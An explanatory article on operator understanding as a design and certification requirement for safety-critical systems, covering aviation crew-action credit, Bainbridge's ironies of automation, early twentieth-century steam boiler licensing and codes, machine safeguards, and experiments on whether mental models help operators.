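# Operator understanding as a design and certification requirement for safety-critical systems

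## What it means for an operator to understand a system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can kill, injure or cause major damage. Examples include airliners, nuclear reactors, steam boilers and hospital infusion pumps. Most have an operator, which here means the person who runs or supervises the system in use, such as a pilot, a nurse or a boiler engineer, rather than the company that owns it. For more than a century, some safety rules have required operators to understand the machines in their charge. Other rules push designers to build machines that stay safe even when the operator does not understand them, and the same rulebook often contains both kinds of rule.

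### The basic terms

Understandability is a property of the system, defined by how easily its intended operators can grasp its workings, state and limits. Operator understanding is a person's ability to predict, explain and correct what the system does. Either can exist without the other, because an untrained operator may not understand a clearly designed machine, and a patient engineer can come to know a very obscure one well.

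Whether a system is understandable depends on the intended group, because a system that is clear to one group may be opaque to another. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a target group's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. Its running example is a smart coffee machine, whose target groups include consumers, maintenance workers and software developers. The definition uses the word "contributes" because explaining usually takes several exchanges.

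Transparency means showing the operator the system's state, intentions, reasons or uncertainty. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for its outputs that people can use. The term usually applies to machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A system can have both and still confuse its operator, if the operator misreads the display or cannot use the reasons.

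Usage in the literature is looser. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists "transparency to personnel" among the factors that affect operator error, but it uses the phrase to mean whether staff can follow the design logic of the plant and its instruments, which is closer to understandability.

The same NRC document, which sets out a method for estimating how often operators fail, defines understanding as combining pieces of information with a person's mental model to make sense of a situation. A mental model is the operator's internal picture of how the system works, used to predict its behaviour. The NRC treats failure of understanding as a separate failure mode from failures to detect a signal, decide, carry out an action or coordinate between teams. For example, an operator can notice every alarm but misinterpret them because their mental model of the plant is wrong.

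*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) describes understanding as a grasp that lets a person reason, explain, predict and act. It also warns of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Asking operators whether they understand a system is therefore a poor way to find out. A regulator who wants evidence has to set them a task, such as predicting what the machine will do next or finding a fault.

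### How it works, what it is doing, where it stops being reliable

Ordinary cruise control in a car, the older kind without radar, shows that "understanding the system" covers at least three kinds of knowledge.

A driver using cruise control may need to know how it works. It compares the car's speed with a set speed and opens or closes the throttle to make them match. A driver who knows this can predict that the car may exceed the set speed on a long, steep descent, because the device can slow the car only by closing the throttle.

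The driver also has to know what the cruise control is doing now. Touching the brake suspends it but leaves the set speed in memory. A driver who leaves a motorway with the speed set at 110 kilometres an hour, forgets that this speed is still stored, and presses "resume" in a village will feel the car surge forward. That driver may understand perfectly how cruise control works and be wrong only about its current state.

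Understanding the device also means knowing the conditions in which it stops being reliable. On ice, a driven wheel can spin while the device keeps applying power. Because the device has no sensor for the road ahead, it will also hold its speed as the car approaches stationary traffic.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) distinguishes an operator's long-term knowledge of a process from "working storage", the operator's running picture of its current state, including predictions and decisions already made about it. Operators gain long-term knowledge through months of practice, but they also need time to build up working storage whenever they take over the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

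An operator can sometimes work out a system's limits from its mechanism, as with the car on the descent. With machine learning, this is often impossible. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that justify a particular decision from explanations that teach how the system behaves more generally, for instance by showing how far an input would have to move before the output changed. They find that the research literature largely ignores the second kind. But an operator given only the first kind could receive a sensible reason for every output and never learn which cases the system handles badly.

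Sheh and Monteath also distinguish between explanations that draw on the process that produced a decision and rationalisations made after the fact. A rationalisation fits the behaviour observed so far but may differ from the real process in ways that only probing can reveal. They accept that a plausible rationalisation may be good enough for the user of a service robot, but they consider it vital to know which kind of explanation one has when predicting the behaviour of a critical system. They add that the end user may be unable to tell.

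### Credit for operator action

Regulators face these questions when they certify a design or a person. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that the design or person meets the applicable requirements. A means of compliance is an accepted way of showing that a requirement is met. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes one for aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and lets manufacturers propose another. In some industries the applicant presents an assurance case, or safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

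In each of these settings, designers may count on the operator to act correctly and claim a reduction in calculated risk on that basis. This reduction is called credit for operator action. If the operator misreads the machine, the actual risk is not reduced.

In aviation, the FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must not result from a single failure, and its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. That figure goes back to work by British regulators around Concorde. They estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million per flight hour for all system causes combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred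 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them.

Now take an invented fault that arises once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic unless the crew corrects it. The rate of catastrophe is the rate of the fault multiplied by the share of faults that the crew fails to correct:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

To meet the target, crews may fail only once in 10,000 faults. If they fail once in 100, the same hardware will have one catastrophe every ten million hours, a hundred times the target rate. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would then have, on average, one accident a year instead of one a century.

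In practice the FAA does not ask manufacturers for the probability of crew error, because it does not consider it feasible to estimate at present. If the crew can recognise the failure from its indications, and the required response does not overload them, the analysis may assume that they correct it. This assumption can also change the failure's severity classification. If the crew reliably correct the invented fault, it might rank as "major", a class for which a rate on the order of one in 100,000 hours is acceptable. Without that correction, it is a single failure with a catastrophic result, which the rule forbids.

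The FAA allows this credit only if the manufacturer verifies that the system provides the indication, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and complex situations may require simulator or flight tests. Crew action must not replace proper system design. Even so, a crew that would fail once in 100 faults and a crew that would fail once in 10,000 can both pass, because a panel of experts can't readily tell them apart. Testing would not easily distinguish them either, because a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail no more than once in 10,000 faults.

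The NRC's method for quantifying human error combines the probability that people fail in their thinking or actions despite having enough time with the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. If the first is 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 200, the chance of failure by either route is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5 per cent. Analysts start from a database of human error and adjust for factors such as training, task complexity and how familiar the situation is. This makes the assumption about the operator explicit, so others can dispute it. The estimate still depends on judgement, and the NRC cautions that analysts who skip the systematic study of the scenario may underestimate the risk or reach different answers from one another.

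### Securing the understanding, or removing the need for it

If a designer learns that crews fail one time in 100, one option is to make sure operators understand the system, through training, clearer displays, warnings that people cannot confuse with one another, or a simpler mechanism. In the hypothetical example, these measures would have to cut the crew's failures by a factor of 100.

The designer can also reduce the dependence on the crew by preventing the fault, correcting it automatically or limiting the harm it can do. Suppose the designer adds an automatic device that corrects the fault but fails once in 1,000 times. The crew then faces an uncorrected fault once in 100 million hours, and even a crew that fails one time in ten meets the target. If the device fails only once in 10,000 times, the system meets the target even if the crew never corrects the fault. These calculations hold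 only if the device and the crew fail independently. If one broken sensor can both disable the device and mislead the crew, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

Designers normally combine safeguards that work whatever the crew believes, such as backup systems and the isolation of one system from another, with safeguards that depend on what the crew believes, such as failure warnings and crew procedures. The FAA lists all four as fail-safe techniques and considers any one technique seldom adequate alone.

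Adding automation also changes the operator's job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied this change, mainly in industrial process plants. "Ironies of Automation" argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove people from the system, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic control and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more than average skill, because it tends to happen when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

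Automation erodes the skills an operator needs to take over manual control. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn to control a process only by acting and seeing the result. They do not retain classroom theory without practice. Manual skill also deteriorates, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may make the process oscillate on taking over. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator who has not been controlling the process also has no detailed picture of its current state in working storage, and so must act quickly on very little information at takeover.

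Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can detect abnormal conditions, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, an operator cannot check those decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

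Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment. Some of its claims are better supported than others. The claim that attention is limited rests on laboratory studies, while Bainbridge speculates that a display that is too easy to read may teach the operator less about the process. The problem outlasted the plants that prompted it. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the paper to assess how well designers had dealt with the problem since.

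Bainbridge proposed ways to secure operators' understanding or remove the need for it, and did not conclude that designers should automate less. Operators can maintain their understanding through a spell of hands-on control in each shift and simulator practice in general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The choice between securing understanding and removing the need for it depends largely on how much time is available and whether the process can simply stop. If shutdown is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses may give operators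 more time. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if designers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

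## Steam boilers, 1900 to 1915: examining the engineer and redesigning the machine

By 1900 steam boilers powered factories, mines, ships and farm machinery, and some governments required anyone in charge of a large one to hold a certificate. In the United States, licensing began on steamboats. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, spent six years studying boiler explosions and recommended that engineers meet standards of experience, knowledge and character. Congress at first only made owners compensate the families of passengers killed through neglect. It set no qualifications for engineers because these were widely thought too difficult to put into effect, and explosions did not decline. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law, under which federal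 inspectors checked the boilers and licensed the engineers who ran them.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells much of this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The steamboat system set up under the 1852 law was still running half a century later. *The Licensed Officers of the Steamers of the Great Lakes* (Trimble, 1907) describes local inspectors who examined applicants and refused a licence to any officer who could not properly hear the bell and whistle signals. But that law did not cover locomotives or the stationary boilers in factories, which continued to have accidents.

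### What the engineer had to infer

At 80 pounds per square inch, a typical working pressure in 1890, water boils at about 160 degrees Celsius instead of 100. If the boiler's shell tears, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam almost at once, with enough force to bring down a building. Nobody can intervene at that stage, so the engineer had to act in the hours or years before, while the boiler was becoming unsafe. The evidence was indirect because nobody could see inside a working boiler.

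The water level mattered because water cooled the plates that the fire heated. If the level fell below the top of those plates, the metal overheated, softened and could give way at ordinary pressure. The engineer read the level from a glass tube joined to the boiler above and below the waterline. Impure water left scale, which could block a connection so that the glass still showed water after the level in the boiler had fallen. An engineer who trusted the glass would then keep stoking a boiler that was running dry.

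For pressure there was a gauge and a safety valve. In the lever type, steam pushes up on a disc while a weight hung on a lever holds it down. Suppose the disc has an area of 7 square inches and presses on the lever 4 inches from the pivot, and a 70-pound weight hangs 32 inches from the pivot. Ignoring the weight of the lever itself, the valve opens at

(70 × 32) / (7 × 4) = 80 pounds per square inch

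Sliding the weight another 8 inches along the lever raises this to 100. Anyone who wanted more work from the engine could do it in seconds, and would notice no harm if the boiler happened to hold.

Whether the boiler held depended on the metal. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. A shell 60 inches across, made of plate three-eighths of an inch thick and working at 80 pounds per square inch, carries a stress of 6,400 pounds per square inch. If corrosion removes half the thickness, the stress doubles with no change in the pressure gauge reading.

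For much of the nineteenth century, neither operators nor designers understood boilers well. Leveson's steam essay describes how engineers learned a great deal about the engine but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler grew too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. They had assumed that owners and operators would behave rationally and capably, but the operators had little training, and both groups could gain by overriding the safety devices. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), adds that many users turned up the pressure from the 30 pounds that had been typical in 1850.

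### New Zealand's examinations, grade by grade

New Zealand, then a British colony, specified in unusual detail what a boiler engineer had to know. The New Zealand Gazette's *Machinery Inspection Regulations*, dated 8 March 1904, implemented the Inspection of Machinery Act of 1902. A Board of Examiners issued certificates to engineers. Every applicant needed testimonials from employers stating the size of the engines and boilers he had worked, and a certificate of sobriety and good conduct for the past year.

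The size of the engine determined which certificate its driver needed. The regulations gave cylinder size in "circular inches", the square of the diameter in inches, so a single cylinder 12 inches across measured 144 circular inches. A stationary engine up to that size, with a boiler of no more than 15 horsepower, needed no certificated driver. The driver of a larger engine needed a second-class certificate up to 200 circular inches, equal to a single cylinder about 14 inches across, and a first-class certificate above that.

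A second-class driver had to be at least 19, be able to read and write English, and have spent either six months helping with an engine or boiler or two years in an engineering workshop. The examination was oral. According to the New Zealand Gazette, the candidate had to know the parts of engines and boilers and their uses, including how to feed a boiler and keep it clean, and to explain how he would overcome simple defects.

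The first-class candidate also had to work out a lever safety valve of the kind shown above, given the area of the valve, and calculate the coal in a bunker. He had to sketch working parts by hand, describe how the different boilers were put together and braced internally, and explain what to do about decay and corrosion. He also had to "understand the principle of steam-engines much more fully" than a second-class driver. The regulations defined the standard only by this comparison, so the examiner decided how much understanding was enough.

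The next grade up was the extra first-class engineer. Candidates had to have served five years as an apprentice and already hold a first-class certificate. They had to extract square and cube roots, describe any class of stationary engine and every class of stationary boiler, "understand their construction", and calculate the strength of any part. They also had to interpret and draw conclusions from indicator cards, which are traces of the pressure inside the cylinder through each stroke. Their sketches had to be good enough for someone to make the part from them. Yet the colony's extra first-class certificate entitled its holder to run exactly the same engines as an ordinary first-class driver.

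Drivers of mine winding engines, which raised and lowered people in a cage, had to answer oral questions about mine signals and the indicators showing the cage's position in the shaft. These questions tested knowledge of the machine's present state rather than its principles. The drivers also had to know how to prevent priming, in which a boiler sends water into the engine along with the steam. According to the New Zealand Gazette, drivers of locomotives and traction engines, the steam tractors of the period, had to "understand" the use of every cock, gauge, valve and connection on the boiler, and the effect of impure water. They also had to know the rule of the road, say how they would make temporary repairs and not be colour-blind. The size exemption did not apply to winding, locomotive or traction engines.

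Questions about defects made the candidate use his mental model of the boiler, but none of the listed requirements tested him at a working boiler with a fault. The Board relied on testimonials for practical skill, and a man might describe a blocked gauge glass correctly in the inspector's office but miss one on a night shift. Some existing drivers avoided the examination. The certificate forms, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Engineers' Certificates*, include a "certificate of service" for stationary drivers who qualified by proof of past work.

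### Maine's failed bills and the Massachusetts law

The same idea met years of resistance in Maine. *An Act for the better protection of life and property* (1905), a House bill, would have created three state examiners and three classes of licence, divided at 50 and 100 horsepower. Applicants would have needed three years' experience and answered questions on the construction and operation of boilers, engines, pumps and hydrants. The House tabled the bill that February and had it printed, but it went no further.

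The law Maine enacted in March 1907 was much narrower. *An Act requiring Steam Plants in school buildings, churches and other public buildings to be in charge of competent persons* (1907) covered only heating plants. The examiners were the municipal officers, who might know nothing about boilers, and they did not need to test anyone who had already worked as a machinist or steam engineer. Ten residents could have an operator suspended by complaining in writing that he was incompetent, negligent or intemperate.

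Supporters of statewide licensing backed three more bills, none of which became law. *An Act for the protection of life and property* (1909) would have given state examiners authority over equipment as well as engineers, including the power to order the replacement of any valve or gauge they thought unsafe. A 1915 bill of nearly the same title proposed a licensing board and a "practical examination", and legislators introduced almost the same text in 1917. The legislature instead passed *An Act Authorizing Municipal Officers to Appoint Examiners of Steam Engineers* (1917), which required a written examination but applied only to places with at least 40,000 inhabitants, which in Maine meant Portland. Anyone who had run a steam plant for a year could get a licence for the same grade without taking the examination.

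Massachusetts had already passed *An Act To Regulate Steam Engineering* in 1895 and *An Act Relative To The Licensing Of Engineers And Firemen* in 1899. The classes in force today, in the Massachusetts General Laws' *Classes of Licenses and Work Permitted* (2020), are so close to those in Maine's 1915 bill that the Maine drafters probably copied an earlier version of the Massachusetts classes. A first-class engineer may run any steam plant, and a second-class engineer may run engines of up to 150 horsepower each. For a special licence, the examiner tests the applicant on one named plant "and no other".

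That special licence requires an operator to know one particular plant, whereas New Zealand's first-class driver had to know engines and boilers in general and could then take charge of an unfamiliar boiler house. The holder of a special licence might know every valve in one building but not how to run the plant in the next. The narrower test made sense for the owner of a single small boiler, and Massachusetts limits it to smaller plants.

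The Massachusetts statute, *Inspection of Boilers, Air Tanks, Etc*, now puts operators' licences, including those for nuclear plant operators, in the same chapter as the rules for building and inspecting boilers. Licensing had a separate origin from the construction rules, which followed a disaster.

### Safety on the drawing board

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the four floors collapsed on one another and trapped survivors in the fire. The factory had a chief engineer, David Rockwell, and a high-pressure boiler only two years old. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory had shut down the newer boiler for maintenance and gone back to its old one.

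A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance and inspection company, found no sign of careless handling and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", as quoted in J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). A company that inspected boilers had reason to prefer that explanation, and the City of Brockton calls the boiler "over-worked", which would point to how the factory ran it. But if the manager was right, examining engineers could not have helped, because an engineer can't act on a crack that nobody can find. The remedy then had to be a change in how manufacturers built boilers and how long owners kept them. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules and in 1907 passed an act on the operation and inspection of boilers, over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". The American Society of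 Mechanical Engineers published a 114-page national code in 1915.

The principle was older than the code. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) traces it to an 1891 paper by John H. Cooper, the first presented to the same society on the safe design of machinery. Cooper held that wiser engineers foresee the dangers of a new machine and build safety into the original design, instead of adding devices after somebody has been hurt.

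John Calder's *The Prevention of Factory Accidents*, published in England in 1899, gave a practical reason for manufacturers to fit guards to their machines. The law could eventually compel factory owners to fit them, but a great many small owners had neither the workshop nor the aptitude to do it well, and Calder believed nothing could replace good fencing fitted by the maker. He expected the market to reward makers of safe machines, so he thought legislation would probably be unnecessary. By 1911, after moving to the United States, he had abandoned that expectation and was calling for laws to force manufacturers to supply safe products.

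American insurers had their own reasons to press for safer machines. New workers' compensation laws, beginning with a 1911 Wisconsin law that survived a court challenge, made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. A bureau of insurance companies commissioned the engineer Carl Hansen to compile a handbook of safeguards, *Universal Safety Standards*. In its preface, Hansen (1914) answered the criticism that the book paid too little attention to the human element. He argued that where a machine was the immediate cause of an accident, a proper safeguard would have prevented it even if the workman was careless.

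Some of Hansen's boiler rules provide protection that doesn't depend on the operator. They prohibit any other valve between the boiler and the point where the safety valve discharges, so nobody can shut off the safety valve by mistake. Each boiler sharing a steam line needs a non-return valve to stop steam from the others flowing back into it. Steam engines need an independent device that stops them if they overspeed. Other rules still depend on people. Each boiler must have a steam gauge and a water gauge, which help only if somebody reads them correctly, and a licensed company or public authority must inspect the boiler regularly.

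Hansen argued more sharply in 1915 that forgetfulness was a universal frailty, "not a crime deserving of capital punishment", and that designers should prevent it from causing harm. If safety depended on a person doing something, the machine should mechanically prevent work from continuing until it was done.

The two-hand control on a power press shows how this can be done. A press drives a die onto a sheet of metal and any hand in the way. In many factories, workers signalled by taps or coloured lights that their hands were clear, and the operator then tripped the press. If a press makes 4,000 strokes a day and the crew misjudge one stroke in 100,000, they will hurt somebody about every 25 working days, even though each of them is careful almost all the time.

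Henry Ford's safety department changed the trip mechanism on its presses so that the operator had to press two buttons about a foot apart, well away from the die. Louis Resnick reported the change in 1920, and the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety retells it in *"Can't Rather than Don't" Makes Injuries Impossible*. A press worked by two people would not close until they held down four buttons, and one worked by three people needed six. Because starting the stroke required both hands on the buttons, a worker who forgot the danger, or had never understood it, still couldn't close the press on those hands.

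The device has limits. A worker can free a hand by wedging one button down, so a better circuit requires the operator to release both buttons and press them together for every stroke. If the die falls slowly, a worker may let go and reach in before it lands, so the designer has to set the buttons far enough away or make the press stop on release. A fourth person at a three-person press has no buttons, so the device does not protect them. The designer has to understand the hazards once, and whoever maintains or modifies the press has to understand them afterwards, but operators no longer need that knowledge on every stroke.

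Boilers were harder to safeguard mechanically than presses. A press is dangerous only during its stroke, which a mechanism can block, but a boiler is dangerous whenever it is under pressure, and it must be fed and cleaned throughout. The lead plug, an attempt at an automatic safeguard, disappointed because its designers misunderstood what happened inside the boiler.

### What the explosion figures can show

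Leveson's steam essay reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate per head was roughly fourteen times higher. British deaths had fallen sharply after the authorities began enforcing high standards in the late nineteenth century.

The British standards covered design, manufacture and operation together, so it is unclear how much of the difference in deaths is due to the engineers' licences. The Grover factory explosion alone accounts for about 15 per cent of the year's American deaths, if the total includes it. Neither figure is adjusted for the number of boilers in use or the pressures they carried. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after ASME was founded in 1880, but industry was growing fast and raising its pressures, so the number of explosions could rise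 even while the average boiler became safer.

The 1852 steamboat law offers a slightly better test. After it passed, steamboat accidents fell, while accidents continued with locomotive and factory boilers, which the law did not cover. This is reasonable evidence that regulation worked, but the law introduced inspection and licensing together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Separating the effects of licensing and construction codes would require data on deaths per boiler in places that had one without the other. Massachusetts came close to having licences without a code between its licensing act of 1899 and its boiler act of 1907. The Grover explosion happened in that interval, which shows that licensing was not sufficient, but not how many explosions licensed engineers prevented. Maine created another contrast in 1917, when Portland had licensing and the rest of the state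 did not, but one city has too few explosions for a useful comparison. Maine later regulated the boilers themselves. A 1931 law in the *Acts and Resolves as Passed by the Eighty-fifth Legislature* required owners to register boilers, barred the use of condemned ones, and adopted the ASME code for calculating whether a boiler was safe. Maine now also requires licences for boiler operators across the state, with some exceptions, according to LegalFix, a legal reference site.

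Licences and codes probably dealt with different causes of boiler accidents. A trained engineer could catch low water, a blocked gauge or a tampered valve, while a construction code could reduce hidden defects and weak plates. It is not known how much each contributed to the fall in deaths.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote the steam essay as a warning to software engineers. Software engineering was lagging behind computer hardware, just as boilers had lagged behind engines. The software counterpart of the lead plug is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. The vote protects against errors only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on whether they do. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had left out the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted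 the software to do the same job. They restored hardware protection after a series of massive overdoses.

Leveson favored keeping human operators because removing them would rely on programmers to foresee every eventuality. In an emergency, operators can invent a solution if they have a sound model of the system and usable information about it. In a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, crews recovered from equipment and maintenance faults in 659 cases and made errors in only 10. Because the study covered only emergencies, it cannot show how often pilots cause trouble on otherwise normal flights. It does show that crews can recover from faults, an ability designers would lose by treating them only as a source of error.

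Automation can also weaken that ability. One airline gave its maintenance staff an expert system that recommended decisions, and maintenance quality fell as the staff stopped making their own. Quality recovered when the airline changed the system to supply only information, and only on request. At a British chemical plant, designers had assumed that the operator would shut the plant down immediately after a power failure. When one occurred, the operator watched the computer print a long list of alarms and wondered what to do.

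The analogy between boilers and software is weaker for inspection. An inspector can catch a thinning boiler plate before it fails, but a software error is usually present from the day someone writes it and gives no sign of ageing. This difference does not affect Leveson's narrower point that a safety device is only as good as its designer's understanding of how the system fails and how people will use it.

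### Heinrich and the unsafe act

In the 1930s, workplace safety efforts focused on the worker again. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, studied some 50,000 industrial accidents and in 1929 published a ratio, usually quoted as 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for each serious injury. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) argued that unsafe acts by people cause far more accidents than unsafe conditions. Opponents of mechanical safeguards adopted this argument, and some claimed that carelessness and accident-prone workers caused 85 to 90 per cent of industrial accidents.

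Leveson first objects that the numbers came from companies that investigated their own accidents and benefited from finding the worker at fault. In the nineteenth century, an American employer could avoid paying any damages if the injured person had contributed to the accident in any way. By Heinrich's time, that incentive had weakened because most states made employers pay regardless of fault, but a finding of carelessness still spared a company the cost of changing its machines. Leveson also points out that many accidents, such as falls and lifting injuries, involved no machine. Their persistence after factories fitted guards was not evidence that the guards had failed.

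Counting causes is also difficult because an accident can have more than one. When a press crushes a hand, the worker has put the hand under the die and the manufacturer has built a press that can close on it. An investigator who must choose one cause will probably record the unsafe act, because it came last, even though a two-hand control like the one at Ford would have prevented the injury. Redesign might therefore prevent most accidents even when a table lists 90 per cent of them under "unsafe act", so an employer cannot use the table to decide whether to spend money on training or on a second button.

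## Experiments on whether knowing how a device works helps its operator

New Zealand's boiler examiners assumed that a driver who could explain a steam engine would run it better. Psychologists began testing this assumption in the late 1950s. They usually taught one group how a device works and another group only which controls to use, then compared how well the two groups operated it. The results conflict, largely because the experimenters taught very different things as "how it works".

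### A control panel with and without an explanation

The clearest evidence that explaining a device helps people operate it comes from an experiment by Kieras and Bovair (1983), *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. They gave 40 people a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and taught them to make one of the lights flash. Half of them, the model group, first learned that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. In this explanation, power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector determined which accumulator could discharge into the phaser bank, and each accumulator had its own firing button. The group studied a diagram of these connections and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on.

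The other half, the rote group, heard nothing about phasers. Both groups then had identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and took tests the same day and a week later.

| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 79% | 71% |
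| Shortcuts taken where one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The model group spent an average of 1,141 seconds (19 minutes) learning the explanation and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, the training time saved would equal the time spent on the explanation only after about 15 procedures.

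Knowing how the device worked helped mainly when something malfunctioned. After a week both groups almost always carried out the normal procedures correctly. They differed most when the secondary accumulator had failed. That accumulator had no indicator light, so the operator had to press its button, see that nothing happened, and switch to the main one. All 18 people in the model group who came back for the last test did this, compared with 12 of 19 in the rote group. An operator who knows that two accumulators feed one phaser bank can work out what to try next instead of having to remember which of several similar sequences applies.

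The same knowledge did not help people deal with a broken phaser bank. With this fault, the light for the main accumulator is on, but nothing fires when the operator presses the button. The fault must be in the phaser bank, which both accumulators share, so switching to the secondary accumulator would not help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. After a week, only 2 of 18 in the model group and 4 of 19 in the rote group handled this fault correctly. Most people seem to have replaced the separate malfunction procedures with a single habit of always trying the other accumulator. The model group had passed a test on the facts needed to see why this habit was wrong here, but did not use them.

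The explanation also made people more likely to declare the device broken without pressing the firing button at all. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of the model group's 174 errors (about 49) and 5 per cent of the rote group's 300 (about 15). With emergency equipment it could be the more dangerous mistake, because the operator gives up on a machine that still works.

In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten people no procedures and asked them to think aloud as they worked out how to operate the panel. The five who had learned the model needed an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers for the first time, using a route that required at least seven. Four of the five without the model found a shorter route that required five actions, but took 26 on average to find it. In the first round of malfunctions, the model group averaged about 9 actions per fault and the others 23.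 Fewer than half of the button presses by people without the model made sense given how the device worked, compared with 85 per cent in the model group. Three of the five people without the model suspected the experimenter of tricking them.

By their third round, the people without the model needed no more actions than the model group had needed in its second. They had learned by trial and error, which took time but was harmless on this panel. An operator at a chemical plant cannot safely try two dozen actions to see what happens, so the number of wrong attempts before finding the answer matters more there than eventual skill.

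### Which part of the explanation did the work

The *Star Trek* lesson combined an entertaining story, some explanation of why each component was there, and a description of which components were connected to each other. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these three elements in an experiment with 30 people. All of them had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations, eight of which were malfunctions.

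Two groups of ten learned how the controls related to the internal parts and the paths of power. One group had the *Star Trek* story, and the other had the same diagram with neutral names, such as "pulser" instead of "phaser bank". Both averaged 6.3 actions per situation. A group of five who received no explanation averaged 24.3. Another five studied a lesson of similar length on the imaginary physics of phasers, with a diagram and a test but nothing about the controls. They averaged 17.7, which was not significantly better than no explanation. With only five people in each of these last two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the physics. Knowing the connections had a much larger benefit, cutting the average number of actions by about 70 per cent.

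Kieras then wrote a computer program containing only the connections and some general rules about routing power along a path. The program could infer how to operate the panel, and it predicted how long people would pause before each action in agreement with the recorded times. The necessary knowledge was therefore quite shallow. It covered what feeds an accumulator, what the accumulator feeds and which control is in between, but not how the accumulator stores energy.

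A steam engineer needed the same kind of knowledge to distrust a gauge glass. The engineer had to know how the glass connected to the boiler, since knowing the thermodynamics of steam would not have led anyone to check for a blockage.

### Theory against procedures in a simulated plant

In the same period, other researchers found little or no benefit from explaining how a device works. Their best-known experiment used PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process that Morris, Rouse and Fath (1985) introduced. Participants supervised fluid flowing through a series of tanks joined by valves. They tried to produce as much as possible while finding, repairing and compensating for failures.

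Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, compared four groups that all received minimal instructions. One group received nothing else, one also learned operating procedures, one learned principles (the relationships that govern how the process changes over time), and one learned both. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups that learned procedures kept the process steadier, while learning the principles had no apparent effect.

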